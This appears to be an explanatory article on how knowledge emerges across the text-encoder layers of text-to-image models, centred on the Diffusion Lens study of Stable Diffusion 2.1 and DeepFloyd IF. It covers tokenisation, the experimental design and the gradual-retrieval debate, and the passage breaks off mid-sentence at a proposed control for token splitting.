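# How knowledge emerges across the layers of a text encoder in text-to-image models

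## How a written prompt steers an image generator

A text-to-image system turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most of these systems combine two neural networks. The text encoder is a language model that converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The image model starts from random noise and uses those vectors to guide how it makes the picture. The text encoder is a stack of a couple of dozen layers, and normally only its final output reaches the image model.

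Researchers disagree about what happens inside that stack. When a prompt names a rare animal, the encoder produces vectors from which the image model can draw it. The knowledge needed to produce those vectors might emerge at a few identifiable layers or build up over many.

Most of the evidence comes from two openly released systems. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP ViT-H, an open re-creation of OpenAI's CLIP, as its text encoder. DeepFloyd IF, from Stability AI, uses T5-XXL, the largest version of Google's T5 language model. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied both systems by generating images from the text encoders' intermediate layers. One of their test animals was the dik-dik, a small African antelope, and the prompt "a photo of a dik-dik" serves as the example for each step below.

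### From words to hidden states

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries in CLIP and about 32,000 in T5. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones break into pieces. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, estimate that the T5 tokeniser splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of image captions; even "cube" becomes "cu" and "be". "Dik-dik" almost certainly becomes several tokens, none of which means an antelope. Later computation has to combine these pieces. In an encoder that works from left to right, the whole name is first available at the last subject token, which is the final token of the animal's name.

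The system then fills the sequence to a fixed length with padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own. In Stable Diffusion that length is 77, so most positions hold padding for a prompt this short. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, which is the same in every prompt.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of T5. Each layer of T5's encoder has two parts, attention and an MLP, as does each layer of CLIP's text encoder. Attention lets information move between positions. The new vector at position *i* is a weighted average of transformed vectors at other positions, with weights that the network computes afresh for each prompt. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each position separately. A token's hidden state is the vector that stands for it after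 a given layer.

A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It adds to it. If $h^{l}$ is the hidden state going into a layer, then

$$a = h^{l} + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(h^{l})), \qquad h^{l+1} = a + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(a)).$$

After ten layers, the hidden state at the last token of "dik-dik" is the starting vector plus twenty additions, ten from attention and ten from MLPs. An early layer's contribution stays in this running sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. The sum also gives all the layers a common format, without which there would be little point in feeding an early layer's hidden states to an image model built for the last layer's.

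The "norm" in the formula is layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard size. In T5 it only rescales the numbers. It applies to the copy of the hidden state that goes into attention or the MLP, not to the running sum, so the sum can change in size as the layers add to it. The encoder therefore applies one more normalisation, the final layer norm, after its last layer. The image model has only ever received vectors normalised in this way.

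The text encoder outputs a table with one row per token position, and the image model receives the whole table. A chatbot has an extra output step that turns the hidden state of the latest token into probabilities over the vocabulary, which it uses to predict the next word. An image generator doesn't need this step. The original T5 has a second half, the decoder, which writes text, and DeepFloyd IF leaves it out.

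That includes the rows for padding. Chatbot software usually masks padding so that it has no effect, but text-to-image systems often skip the mask. In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out that CLIP's padding comes after the prompt and can attend to it, so content from the prompt passes into the padding rows. When they blanked out parts of the table, the padding rows affected the image much less than the word rows did, though they think the padding holds something like the picture's style.

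A larger test suggests that padding has even less effect than that in Stable Diffusion 2, close to none. *Padding Tone* (2025) made ten images from each of 500 prompts, replacing either the word rows or the padding rows with rows from an empty prompt. It compared the results with the normal images using KID, a statistical distance where lower means closer. The distance was 0.02 when the padding rows were replaced and 31.09 when the word rows were. Neither study tested DeepFloyd IF.

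### Two kinds of encoder

CLIP learned by matching captions to pictures. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their texts and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training batch held 32,768 pairs. Training pushed each caption's vector towards the vector for its own image and away from the vectors for all the other images in the batch, which makes about a billion wrong pairings per batch. The caption's vector came from only one row of the text encoder's table, the row for a marker at the end of the caption. Training shaped the rows for individual words only through their effect on that row. Stable Diffusion nonetheless passes all the rows to its image model, which had to learn how to use them.

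T5 learned from text alone. Raffel and colleagues took about 750 gigabytes of cleaned-up web pages, removed 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the network to fill in the gaps. Whatever T5-XXL contributes about dik-diks therefore comes from what people wrote about them. The image model had to learn from captioned images how to link T5-XXL's vectors to thin legs and large eyes.

The two encoders also differ in the direction of attention. CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, which sets each token's attention weights to zero for all later positions. In "a photo of a dik-dik", the hidden state for "photo" therefore contains no information about the animal at any layer. Only the animal's own tokens and those after them can carry that information. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other from the first layer, and the hidden state for "photo" or "a" may also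 contain information about the dik-dik. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's mask so that the encoder could be initialized from an existing language model, an option they did not explore further.

Imagen, the Google system whose design DeepFloyd IF follows, uses T5-XXL, a text encoder with no visual training. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared it with CLIP's text encoder. The two did about equally well on ordinary captions. On a harder set of 200 prompts, with unusual combinations, counts and rare words, human raters preferred the images made with T5-XXL for both quality and match to the text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because T5-XXL is also far larger than the CLIP encoder.

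More recent systems tend to use bigger encoders, or several at once. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 combine CLIP with T5 (Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026, *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*), while Qwen-Image uses a large language model as its encoder. FLUX.2 also uses one, either Mistral or Qwen3 depending on the version, according to Spingarn and colleagues. These language models are the type used in chatbots, but the image generator uses their hidden states and does not use their next-word predictions.

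### How the image model uses the vectors

The image model in both of the main test systems is a diffusion model. To train one, engineers take a picture, add a known amount of random noise, and have the network estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and the caption's vectors. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, whose design underlies Stable Diffusion, write the training error as

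$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $z_t$ the noisy picture, $t$ the amount of noise, $\tau(y)$ the encoder's table for the prompt $y$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate. To generate a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, over tens or hundreds of steps. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end. Imagen works on pixels directly: it makes a picture of 64 by 64 and then enlarges it twice, with the text vectors again as a guide.

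The text enters through cross-attention. Each patch of the unfinished image produces a query vector $Q$, and each row of the encoder's table produces a key $K$ and a value $V$. The image model computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In words, each patch compares its query with the keys of all the token rows and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well they match. A patch that is turning into an animal's head can draw mostly on the rows for "dik-dik". The traffic goes one way, and the table stays the same from the first step to the last.

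Most systems add a further trick called classifier-free guidance. At every step the image model makes one estimate with the text, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$, and one without it, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, and combines them as

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

When $w$ is above 1, the system amplifies the difference the text makes. Saharia and colleagues write that Imagen depends critically on this amplification. The picture therefore exaggerates what the vectors contain. An image model will produce some picture even if the vectors contain very little.

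FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 instead put image patches and text rows into one pool, where each can attend to the other. The text rows therefore change along with the picture, and the image model can keep processing the prompt on its own. *Padding Tone* found that in FLUX, even padding rows that start with almost no content pick up visual information. Findings about Stable Diffusion 2.1 or DeepFloyd IF, where the table of text rows stays fixed, may well not apply to these models.

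In both main test systems, the text encoder was frozen, meaning its weights did not change while the image model trained. The image model therefore learned to interpret only the encoder's final output and was not trained on the hidden states of earlier layers.

### Storage, retrieval and readability

To ask where an encoder's knowledge of the dik-dik is can mean three different things, which are easy to run together.

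*Storage* concerns the weights, the numbers that training fixes. They must already link the tokens of "dik-dik" to the features of a small antelope before anyone types a prompt. A direct way to test whether particular weights store a fact is to alter them and check whether that fact changes while others stay the same.

*Retrieval* concerns a single run of the encoder and the layer at which the link appears in the hidden states. The starting vectors carry all the information the encoder receives about the prompt, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and its own weights. The dik-dik is therefore present from the start, but only as tokens. Later layers can add what their weights associate with those tokens.

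*Readability* describes whether a particular reader, such as an image model or a language model's own output step, can decode a fact from a given layer. Similarly, Spingarn and colleagues point out that an image model does not necessarily use all the information contained in a vector from the encoder's finished output.

Knowledge may be stored, retrieved and made readable to the image model at different layers. Suppose the MLP in layer 6 stores the link between the word "dik-dik" and the animal, and immediately adds it to the hidden state, but in a form that the image model can't interpret until layer 18 has transformed it. Storage and retrieval would then happen at layer 6, and readability at layer 18. Or suppose ten layers each contribute a little, and the picture changes from a generic antelope to a dik-dik at the layer where the total becomes large enough. The pictures would then change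 abruptly even though retrieval was gradual. Pictures generated from successive layers directly measure readability, so any conclusion about storage or retrieval needs a further argument.

Toker and colleagues put forward the gradual retrieval view, one of two main positions. On this view, knowledge of a concept enters over many layers, from the general to the specific, so an encoder reaches "animal" before "mammal" and "mammal" before "dik-dik". Their evidence is the sequence of pictures from intermediate layers, and they found the pattern clearer in T5 than in CLIP.

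According to the localised knowledge view, the network stores or retrieves a fact at one or a few places, where a researcher could in principle find and edit it. Toker and colleagues associate this view with work by Geva, Meng, Arad and their co-authors, mostly on language models that write text, and present their own results as a departure from it.

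## Making an image from each layer of the text encoder

The Diffusion Lens passes the hidden states from an earlier layer of the text encoder to the image model in place of the encoder's final output, and the image model generates an image from them. The method requires no additional training. Toker and colleagues presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok in August 2024.

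### The formulas

Let $\mathbf{h}^l$ be the whole table of hidden states after $l$ layers. For "a photo of a dik-dik" in Stable Diffusion, this table has 77 rows of 1,024 numbers each. The table $\mathbf{h}^0$ contains the starting vectors, before any layer has run. If the encoder has $L$ layers, normal generation is

$$I = \text{Diff}(ln_f(\mathbf{h}^L)).$$

Here $ln_f$ is the final layer norm and $I$ is the picture. $\text{Diff}$ stands for everything the image model does between the first random noise and the finished image. The Diffusion Lens changes one index:

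$$I = \text{Diff}(ln_f(\mathbf{h}^l)), \qquad l < L.$$

The layers above $l$ play no part in the picture, but the final layer norm still does. For a single row $h$, CLIP's version computes

$$ln_f(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + b,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in that row, $\odot$ means multiplication number by number, and $g$ and $b$ are fixed vectors from training. T5's version has no $\mu$ or $b$ and divides by the row's root mean square. In both cases the norm treats each row separately and uses the same constants for every prompt. It therefore can't move information from one token to another, and it can't supply a fact about dik-diks that the row lacks.

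When Toker and colleagues left this step out and connected intermediate hidden states directly to the image model, the images were meaningless, probably because of a mismatch of scale. They note a similar finding for the logit lens and the tuned lens, two methods of reading the intermediate layers of language models that generate text.

The lens passes on every row of the table, including the padding. The image model was trained on tables of a fixed length, so removing rows would make the input unfamiliar in a second way, in addition to its coming from an early layer. For the same reason, *Padding Tone* swapped rows instead of deleting them.

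Information about the dik-dik may be in rows other than its own, particularly in T5. Because the image model receives the whole table, a picture from layer 8 shows what the model can generate from all the rows together. It doesn't isolate the last subject token, where many studies of language models look for facts.

### Which layers the experiments used

Toker and colleagues sampled every fourth layer and made four images from each, using four different seeds (numbers that fix the random starting noise). They report 25 layers for DeepFloyd IF, which gives 7 sampled layers and 28 images per prompt, and 24 layers for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which gives 6 sampled layers and 24 images per prompt.

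The T5-XXL encoder has 24 layers, so the 25th item is probably $\mathbf{h}^0$, since the software library they used lists the starting vectors together with the layers' outputs. Sampling at 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 gives exactly seven tables, and the layer numbers in their DeepFloyd results fit this.

Stable Diffusion is less straightforward. Its text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H, originally had 24 layers, but the image model doesn't use the last one. Stability AI describes Stable Diffusion 2 as using the encoder's "penultimate text embeddings", which means the output of layer 23. Hugging Face, the company whose software Toker and colleagues used to run both systems, drops the unused layer altogether. Its conversion code ignores the weights of the 24th layer and keeps the final layer norm. Normal generation in Stable Diffusion 2.1 is therefore

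$$I = \text{Diff}(ln_f(\mathbf{h}^{23})),$$

so $L$ is 23. The published total of 24 most likely means 23 layers plus the starting vectors, just as 25 means 24 plus the starting vectors in DeepFloyd.

Toker and colleagues do not list the six layers they sampled in Stable Diffusion. Taking every fourth layer up from 0 would end at layer 20 and miss the last layer, whose images they needed to sort successes from failures. Taking every fourth layer down from 23 would also give six layers, ending at 3. The uncertainty is at most a few layers, too small to confuse an early layer with a late one, but layer numbers from this experiment may not exactly match those in other work on OpenCLIP. Anyone repeating the method with the original 24-layer encoder should treat layer 23 as the last, because the image model never trained on the output of layer 24.

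### One prompt from start to finish

One of the published examples is "A yellow dolphin", in DeepFloyd IF. The procedure is as follows.

1. Tokenise and pad the prompt, run it through the T5 encoder, and keep the tables after layers 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24.
2. Pass each of the seven tables through the final layer norm.
3. Give each result to the image model in place of the usual output, and generate four pictures from it with four seeds.
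4. Ask the same yes-or-no questions about all 28 pictures. For a coloured object there are three: whether a dolphin appears, whether yellow appears, and whether the dolphin is yellow.
5. For each question, find the earliest sampled layer at which the answer is yes. This is the emergence layer.

The yellow dolphin first forms correctly at layer 16, so that is the emergence layer for the third question. The other questions have their own emergence layers, and a dolphin of another colour could well appear earlier.

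An emergence layer of 16 means only that the picture from layer 12 was wrong and the picture from layer 16 was right. One of layers 13 to 16 might have produced the change alone, or all four might have contributed. Sampling every fourth layer can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters in a dispute over whether retrieval is gradual or localised. Toker and colleagues show pictures from all the layers for some prompts, but their measured results come from the sampled layers.

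For groups of prompts, they report the percentage of images at each layer for which the answer is yes, with the standard deviation across seeds. The emergence layer for "common animals" is therefore read from a rising curve and depends on the percentage chosen to count as emergence. A concept can also appear at one layer and disappear at a later one.

The experiments don't need unusual hardware. Toker and colleagues used several types of graphics card, including a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. Their public code, *DiffusionLens*, includes a notebook for trying the method on FLUX.

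### Who judged the pictures

The results depend on people agreeing about what a picture shows. Toker and colleagues hired ten full-time professional annotators in India at $8 an hour. An annotator received a set of 50 images and one yes-or-no question to answer for each image. For celebrities and rare animals such as the dik-dik, the annotators also had reference photographs.

Annotators had instructions to lean towards yes whenever an image might fit the question. This probably makes concepts seem to emerge somewhat earlier than they would under stricter judging. This effect should matter less when comparing two groups of prompts, since the same rule applied to both.

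GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model for answering questions about images, gave roughly 24,600 (37%) of the approximately 66,560 answers, and people gave the rest. The main results use the human answers, except in the experiment on two coloured objects. Human answers there varied so much that the team added GPT-4V's judgements, combining 40 prompts judged by people with 40 judged by the model. The team also considered CLIP and BLIP, two models that link images and text, as cheaper automatic judges. CLIP, used as a classifier, often fails to tell which object has which colour, and BLIP had similar problems in their trials.

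To measure reliability, the team gave 10% of the images to a second annotator. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of answers on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than expected by chance, and 100% means perfect agreement.

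| Question | Answers checked by a second person | Kappa between two people | Kappa between people and GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one particular object present, out of two? | 416 | 48.2% | 63.8% |
| Is the relation between the objects correct? | 208 | 61.4% | 70.1% |
| Is one particular colour present? | 208 | 60.7% | 85.9% |
| Is the familiar animal present? | 52 | 87.2% | 67.2% |
| Is the unfamiliar animal present? | 104 | 81.3% | 72.4% |
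| Is the unfamiliar animal's class present? | 260 | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Does the object named in a natural caption appear? | 357 | 69.7% | 59.5% |

Toker and colleagues call the agreement with GPT-4V high, which is fair for most of the questions. But at least one of their figures for colours must be wrong. They report a kappa of 85.9% and an F1 score (another measure of agreement) of 85.3%, and kappa can't be higher than F1 when the answers are yes or no.

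People agreed least about whether one of two objects was present. Their agreement was 48.2%, only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Toker and colleagues attribute this to early layers, whose pictures often blend the two objects into one. If they are right, people's answers are least reliable around the layers where an object is just emerging.

Recognising a particular animal was much easier. Agreement between people was highest for familiar animals, at 87.2%, although that figure is based on only 52 repeated answers. It was 81.3% for unfamiliar animals, based on twice as many answers. Agreement fell to 59.5% on whether a picture showed the right class of animal, such as a mammal or a bird. The claim that an encoder reaches "mammal" before "dik-dik" depends on both kinds of answer, and the answers about class are less reliable.

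### Leaving out the failures

The main results include only prompts for which every picture from the last layer was correct. For example, if one of the four final pictures of a dik-dik shows a deer, that prompt goes into a separate analysis of failures. Failures made up 10% to 25% of cases in most categories, but the rate was higher for prompts with two coloured objects.

This filter suits the purpose of finding out how an encoder builds a representation that works. We would learn little about when the encoder retrieves an animal if the system couldn't draw that animal at all. But the filter also guarantees that every curve finishes at or near 100%, so correct pictures at the end of a curve are not a finding. The evidence is where and how steeply a curve rises, and whether that differs between kinds of prompt. The results also apply only to concepts that the whole system handles well, which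 may not be typical of everything the encoder has learned.

### Why the method trains nothing new

A common way to study hidden states is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property in them. For example, a probe could learn to predict whether an animal is a mammal from the hidden states after layer 8. Toker and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding probes. A probe can memorise its training examples, so its success may be weak evidence of what the encoder has computed. It also needs labelled data for each property, and labels for fine visual details, such as the features of one species or one person's face, are expensive.

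They raise a related concern about learned projections, which translate an early layer's hidden states into the format of the last layer. Such a projection might add information of its own. The lens uses only weights from the original system, so it has no component trained to find concepts in earlier layers.

Without a translator, a blurred picture from layer 4 could reflect poor readability rather than missing knowledge. *Lenses*, a course chapter by Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), describes how intermediate hidden states in language models can drift away from the form that the last layer requires. The tuned lens corrects this drift with training.

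Bompilwar also objects that the method shows nothing about what the image model itself does. In the formulas, $\text{Diff}$ covers the whole process from the first noise to the final picture. The lens compares inputs to that process without examining its steps, so it can't show how the image model turns a given row into legs or fur.

Toker and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They examined only two text-to-image systems because few were open enough to study. Most of their prompts came from templates, which are simpler and more regular than what people write, although one experiment used human captions. The lens also produces pictures, which someone has to label before drawing any large-scale conclusion. The researchers accept this extra work because they think images give a richer view of a layer than other outputs would.

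They also applied the method only to whole layers, leaving attention heads and individual MLPs for later work. If the dolphin turns yellow at layer 16, the lens can't show whether attention brought the colour to the dolphin's token or an MLP changed information already there. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) extended the idea to the separate contributions of parts within a layer, but in an image encoder.

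## Evidence for gradual retrieval from animals and famous people

The evidence for gradual retrieval comes mainly from two experiments in which the prompt names a single subject, either an animal or a celebrity. Toker and colleagues borrow from psychology the idea that remembering is constructive, meaning that a cue, here the subject's name, starts a process that builds up the memory. If a text encoder works this way, pictures from its middle layers should show the right kind of subject with the wrong details. If it retrieves each concept in one step, the pictures should change directly from something unrelated to the finished subject.

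### Familiar and unfamiliar animals

Toker and colleagues first used animals to test whether concepts that are rare in the training data take more layers than common ones. They estimated rarity from Wikipedia page views between October 2022 and October 2023. An animal whose page averaged at least 1,500 views a day counted as familiar, and one with fewer than 800 as unfamiliar. The researchers chose animals because image generators can draw many uncommon species correctly, which they found wasn't true of uncommon objects or celebrities.

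| Kind | Familiar (20) | Unfamiliar (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | beagle, German shepherd, Labrador retriever, dachshund, bulldog, ragdoll, kangaroo, orca, platypus, narwhal, cougar | aye-aye, dik-dik, tarsier, gerenuk, jerboa, babirusa, saola, galago, vervet, giant anteater |
| Birds | chicken, owl, eagle, ostrich | grebe, spoonbill, bee-eater |
| Fish | salmon, catfish, cod | guppy, celestial pearl danio, herring, pike, walleye |
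| Reptiles | Komodo dragon, king cobra | taipan, copperhead, anilius, skink, bearded dragon |
| Insects | none | ladybug, scarab, blue morpho, cloudless sulphur |

Page views are a rough guide, and some of the sorting looks odd. Most people would recognise a ladybug more readily than a ragdoll, which is a breed of cat. Toker and colleagues therefore checked the lists against LAION2B-en, a collection of English captions and images that developers often use to train image generators. The counts of species names came from Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, in *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models*. A Mann-Whitney test then compared every familiar animal with every unfamiliar one:

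$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{20}\sum_{j=1}^{27} \mathbf{1}[f_i > g_j].$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of captions that name familiar animal $i$, $g_j$ is the number that name unfamiliar animal $j$, and the bracket is 1 when the familiar animal has more captions and one half when they tie. The 47 animals give 540 pairs, and if the lists didn't differ in frequency, the familiar animal would have more captions in about 270 of them, counting each tie as half. The familiar names were more frequent at the 95% confidence level.

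This result concerns the two lists as groups, so a particular "unfamiliar" animal may well appear in more captions than a particular "familiar" one. The check is also less direct for T5, which didn't train on captions, although animals that are common in captions are probably common in web text too.

In DeepFloyd IF, pictures of familiar animals, such as kangaroos, can be correct as early as layer 8 of the text encoder's 24 layers. Unfamiliar animals, such as dik-diks, emerge gradually, and most of the accurate pictures come from the top layers. Stable Diffusion has a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar animals.

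The real gap may be larger, because the main results exclude prompts that failed in the last layer. At typical failure rates for these experiments, that would exclude about three to seven of the 27 unfamiliar species, presumably the hardest ones.

However, some familiar names are less specific. Any owl matches "owl", but "gerenuk" refers to one species of long-necked antelope. The lists don't differ consistently in specificity, since a beagle has to be distinguished from a dachshund, while "skink" covers a whole family of lizards. Matched pairs, such as a well-known antelope and a little-known one, would still make a cleaner comparison.

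The pictures that come before the correct one are stronger evidence of gradual retrieval than the gap between the lists. The gap could also appear if the encoder retrieved each animal in a single step but retrieved rare animals at later layers.

### From "animal" to "dik-dik"

For the unfamiliar animals, annotators answered three questions about each picture, from general to specific:

1. Is there an animal in the image?
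2. Is it the right kind of animal, such as a mammal or a bird?
3. Is it the exact animal in the prompt?

The kinds come from an informal, popular taxonomy because Toker and colleagues thought everyday categories suited a model trained on the wider internet better than scientific ones.

Pictures from early layers showed some animal, those from later layers showed an animal of the right kind, and those from still later layers showed the exact species. Part of this order is guaranteed, because every picture of a dik-dik is also a picture of a mammal. But that doesn't explain why pictures from some layers showed the wrong mammal. Those layers are the strongest evidence for gradual retrieval. They suggest that the encoder's vectors contain some correct information about the dik-dik before they contain enough to identify it, which would not happen if the encoder looked up the animal in one step.

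The image model could produce some of these halfway pictures without help from the encoder. Given vague vectors, it might draw a common furry animal by default. Ten of the 27 unfamiliar species are mammals, so this default would count as the right kind of animal for more than a third of the list. The fish, reptiles and insects make a better test, because an image model is less likely to draw one of them by default. Separate results for each kind of animal would show how much the default contributes.

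Detail also improves after the right animal has appeared. In the published pictures of a tarsier, a small primate with enormous eyes, the animal becomes more accurate and realistic with each successive layer. This refinement is harder to interpret than a change from one kind of animal to another, because a later layer might add facts about tarsiers or only make the vectors easier for the image model to use.

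### Famous people

Toker and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 30 celebrities, using prompts such as "A photo of Steve Jobs". The questions again ran from general to specific. Annotators said whether the picture contained a person, whether that person matched the celebrity's self-identified gender, whether the style was right, and whether the facial features were recognisable.

The results for famous people followed the same pattern as those for animals. The overall human form came first, and recognisable facial features appeared only in the final layers. Fame didn't make faces appear in earlier layers, whereas familiarity did have that effect for the kangaroo. Likeness is a stricter test, though, because small errors that leave a kangaroo recognisable make a face look like someone else's.

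The celebrity experiment extends the finding from animals to people, but it doesn't compare subjects by frequency. All 30 people had to be famous enough for the systems to draw them, so the experiment can't show whether less famous faces emerge later.

The order of the answers also has a simpler explanation for people than for animals. The name "Steve" suggests a man, so an encoder could supply the right gender without having retrieved anything about Steve Jobs in particular. Stronger evidence that the encoder had partly retrieved the person would be if the middle layers yielded something the first name doesn't suggest, such as his glasses or black turtleneck. The question about style comes closest to testing this.

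### The contrast between T5 and CLIP

The plots for the three animal questions look similar in the two systems, but Toker and colleagues saw two different patterns when they examined the pictures themselves.

With T5, one layer produces an image of an unspecified animal, a later layer a mammal, and a still later layer the species in the prompt. With CLIP, the first layer that produces a meaningful image already shows something close to the final animal, and later layers mainly refine its features. Toker and colleagues suggest that the training objective, training data or architecture might explain this difference. Their two systems differ in all three, and also in their image models, so the experiment can't separate the causes.

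This contrast comes from looking at examples and doesn't appear in the measured curves. Curves that average over many animals could look alike even if the individual animals behave differently. A stronger test would be to count, for each species, the layers between the first picture of the right kind of animal and the first picture of the right species. If the contrast is real, that count should usually be large for T5 and close to zero for CLIP.

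CLIP could also pass from "mammal" to "dik-dik" between two sampled layers and leave no trace of the intermediate stage.

T5's tokeniser has the smaller vocabulary, so it probably breaks more of the animals' names into pieces. Some of T5's slower progress might also come from putting those pieces together. Counting the tokens in each name under both tokenisers would be an easy first check.

The experiments show individual animals going through the full sequence from general to specific only in T5. For CLIP, they show that unfamiliar animals emerge later and that their details improve, which is a weaker form of gradual retrieval.

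### When the system can't draw the subject

Toker and colleagues divided the failed prompts into complete failures, where no layer's output produced a correct image, and prompts where an earlier layer's output did but the last layer's did not.

When the last layer failed on simple prompts about coloured objects or relations between objects, some earlier layer produced a correct picture about 80% of the time. When it failed on celebrities or unfamiliar animals, the earlier layers very rarely succeeded. Toker and colleagues infer that in most of these cases the model "does not encode the information at all".

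The pattern fits the idea that later layers add to what the encoder has retrieved and rarely destroy it. But it doesn't help distinguish gradual from localised retrieval, because an encoder that stored each animal at a single layer would also fail at every layer for an animal it hadn't stored.

The pattern also leaves open whether the encoder or the image model lacks the knowledge. T5 might produce vectors that distinguish a saola (a rare, antelope-like relative of cattle) from every other animal, but the image model might still fail to draw one because it was trained on too few captioned photographs of saolas. The picture would then be wrong whichever layer was used. This is a realistic possibility, because Samuel and colleagues found that image generators under-represent concepts that are rare in their training data. Testing the encoder's vectors directly, without generating a picture,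 could distinguish the two explanations.

### The conclusion about distributed knowledge

In discussing these results, Toker and colleagues conclude cautiously that "some information is distributed across layers", so the model can retrieve knowledge bit by bit instead of all at one point. They offer this as an alternative to work that treats language models as key-value memories, in which particular layers hold particular facts. In their introduction, they describe knowledge retrieval as gradual without the qualifier "some".

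"Distributed" could mean two things here. Many layers might each contribute a little to the same piece of knowledge, so that no single layer holds the link between the name "dik-dik" and the animal. Or one layer might contribute "mammal", another "antelope" and a third "dik-dik", in which case knowledge of each property could still be localised. Both would produce the same sequence of pictures, so the animal and celebrity experiments, which show only the combined output of all the layers up to a given point, can't distinguish between them.

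Toker and colleagues also compare their results with earlier research on image-recognition networks, which found a hierarchy of features from one layer to the next. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the hierarchy in those networks runs from simple visual patterns such as edges to whole objects, while the one in the text encoder runs from general to specific facts about one subject.

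### Rare names often have more pieces

Tokenisers are more likely to split the names of unfamiliar animals than those of familiar ones, which could also make unfamiliar animals emerge at later layers. An encoder might spend the extra layers assembling the name "gerenuk" from its tokens, and then retrieve the animal as quickly as it retrieves a kangaroo.

T5 assembles the meaning of "pelican" from three tokens, "pe", "lic" and "an". In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) used the FLUX image generator to produce a picture from the final vector of one token at a time, replacing all the others with padding. Only "lic" produced a pelican, which shows that T5's layers had gathered the meaning of the whole word into a fragment that means nothing by itself. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough to produce what the word or phrase named.

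In the remaining cases, the item was usually missing from the normal image too. This matters for the failed animal prompts because a system that can't assemble an animal's name may look the same as one that has no knowledge of the animal. But *Follow the Flow* left out prompts with rare words, so it can't show how often systems fail to assemble names like "gerenuk".

Estimates of how many layers assembly takes come from language models that write text. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the hidden state of a word's last token from each layer of Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 model. They inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Using states from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced 64% of the words that its tokeniser splits. It needed as many as 15 layers for some words and could not reproduce 23% from any layer.

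Assembly also affects the recall of facts. Llama 2 named the capitals of countries correctly 95% of the time when each country's name was a single token, and 88% of the time when the researchers split the name into two tokens. When they then blocked the few MLP outputs that carried the assembled country name, accuracy fell to 41%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs reduced it only to 74%.

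Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured assembly more closely. They took common English words that a tokeniser would normally keep whole, ran each one both whole and in pieces, and compared the hidden states. In twelve language models, assembly took place mainly in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Splitting a word into three pieces instead of two added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

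If assembly takes 30% of the layers, it would be largely over by about layer 7 in a 24-layer encoder. Token splitting could then explain a delay of a few layers, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between a familiar animal at layer 8 and an unfamiliar one near the top.

The estimate is least reliable for the names that matter here. Busigin and Pinter needed the whole word for comparison, so they excluded words with no single-token form, a rule that would almost certainly exclude "gerenuk". Llama 2 never reproduced some words, which suggests that some names are much harder than average. Neither study tested T5 or CLIP. Assembly also took longer, five to ten layers, in models that represent word order as CLIP does, by learning a separate vector for each position in the text.

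Names made of several words raise a related problem. Language models combine the words of names such as "Beats Music" in their early layers, according to research reviewed in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025). Several of the unfamiliar animals have names that are misleading when read word by word, such as "cloudless sulphur", a butterfly, and "bearded dragon", a lizard. If an early layer produced a picture of a dragon with a beard, it would mean that the encoder hadn't yet combined the words, and would reveal little about its knowledge of lizards.

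### A control for token splitting

A direct control would split a familiar animal's name into several tokens, as happens with rare animals' names. "Chicken" is almost certainly a single token in both encoders, but a researcher can bypass the tokeniser and enter it as two or three pieces. The Diffusion Lens would then give one emergence layer for the whole word and one for the split word.

Let $e$ be the emergence layer and $k$ the number of pieces in the rare animal's name. The gap between a rare animal and a familiar one then divides into two parts:

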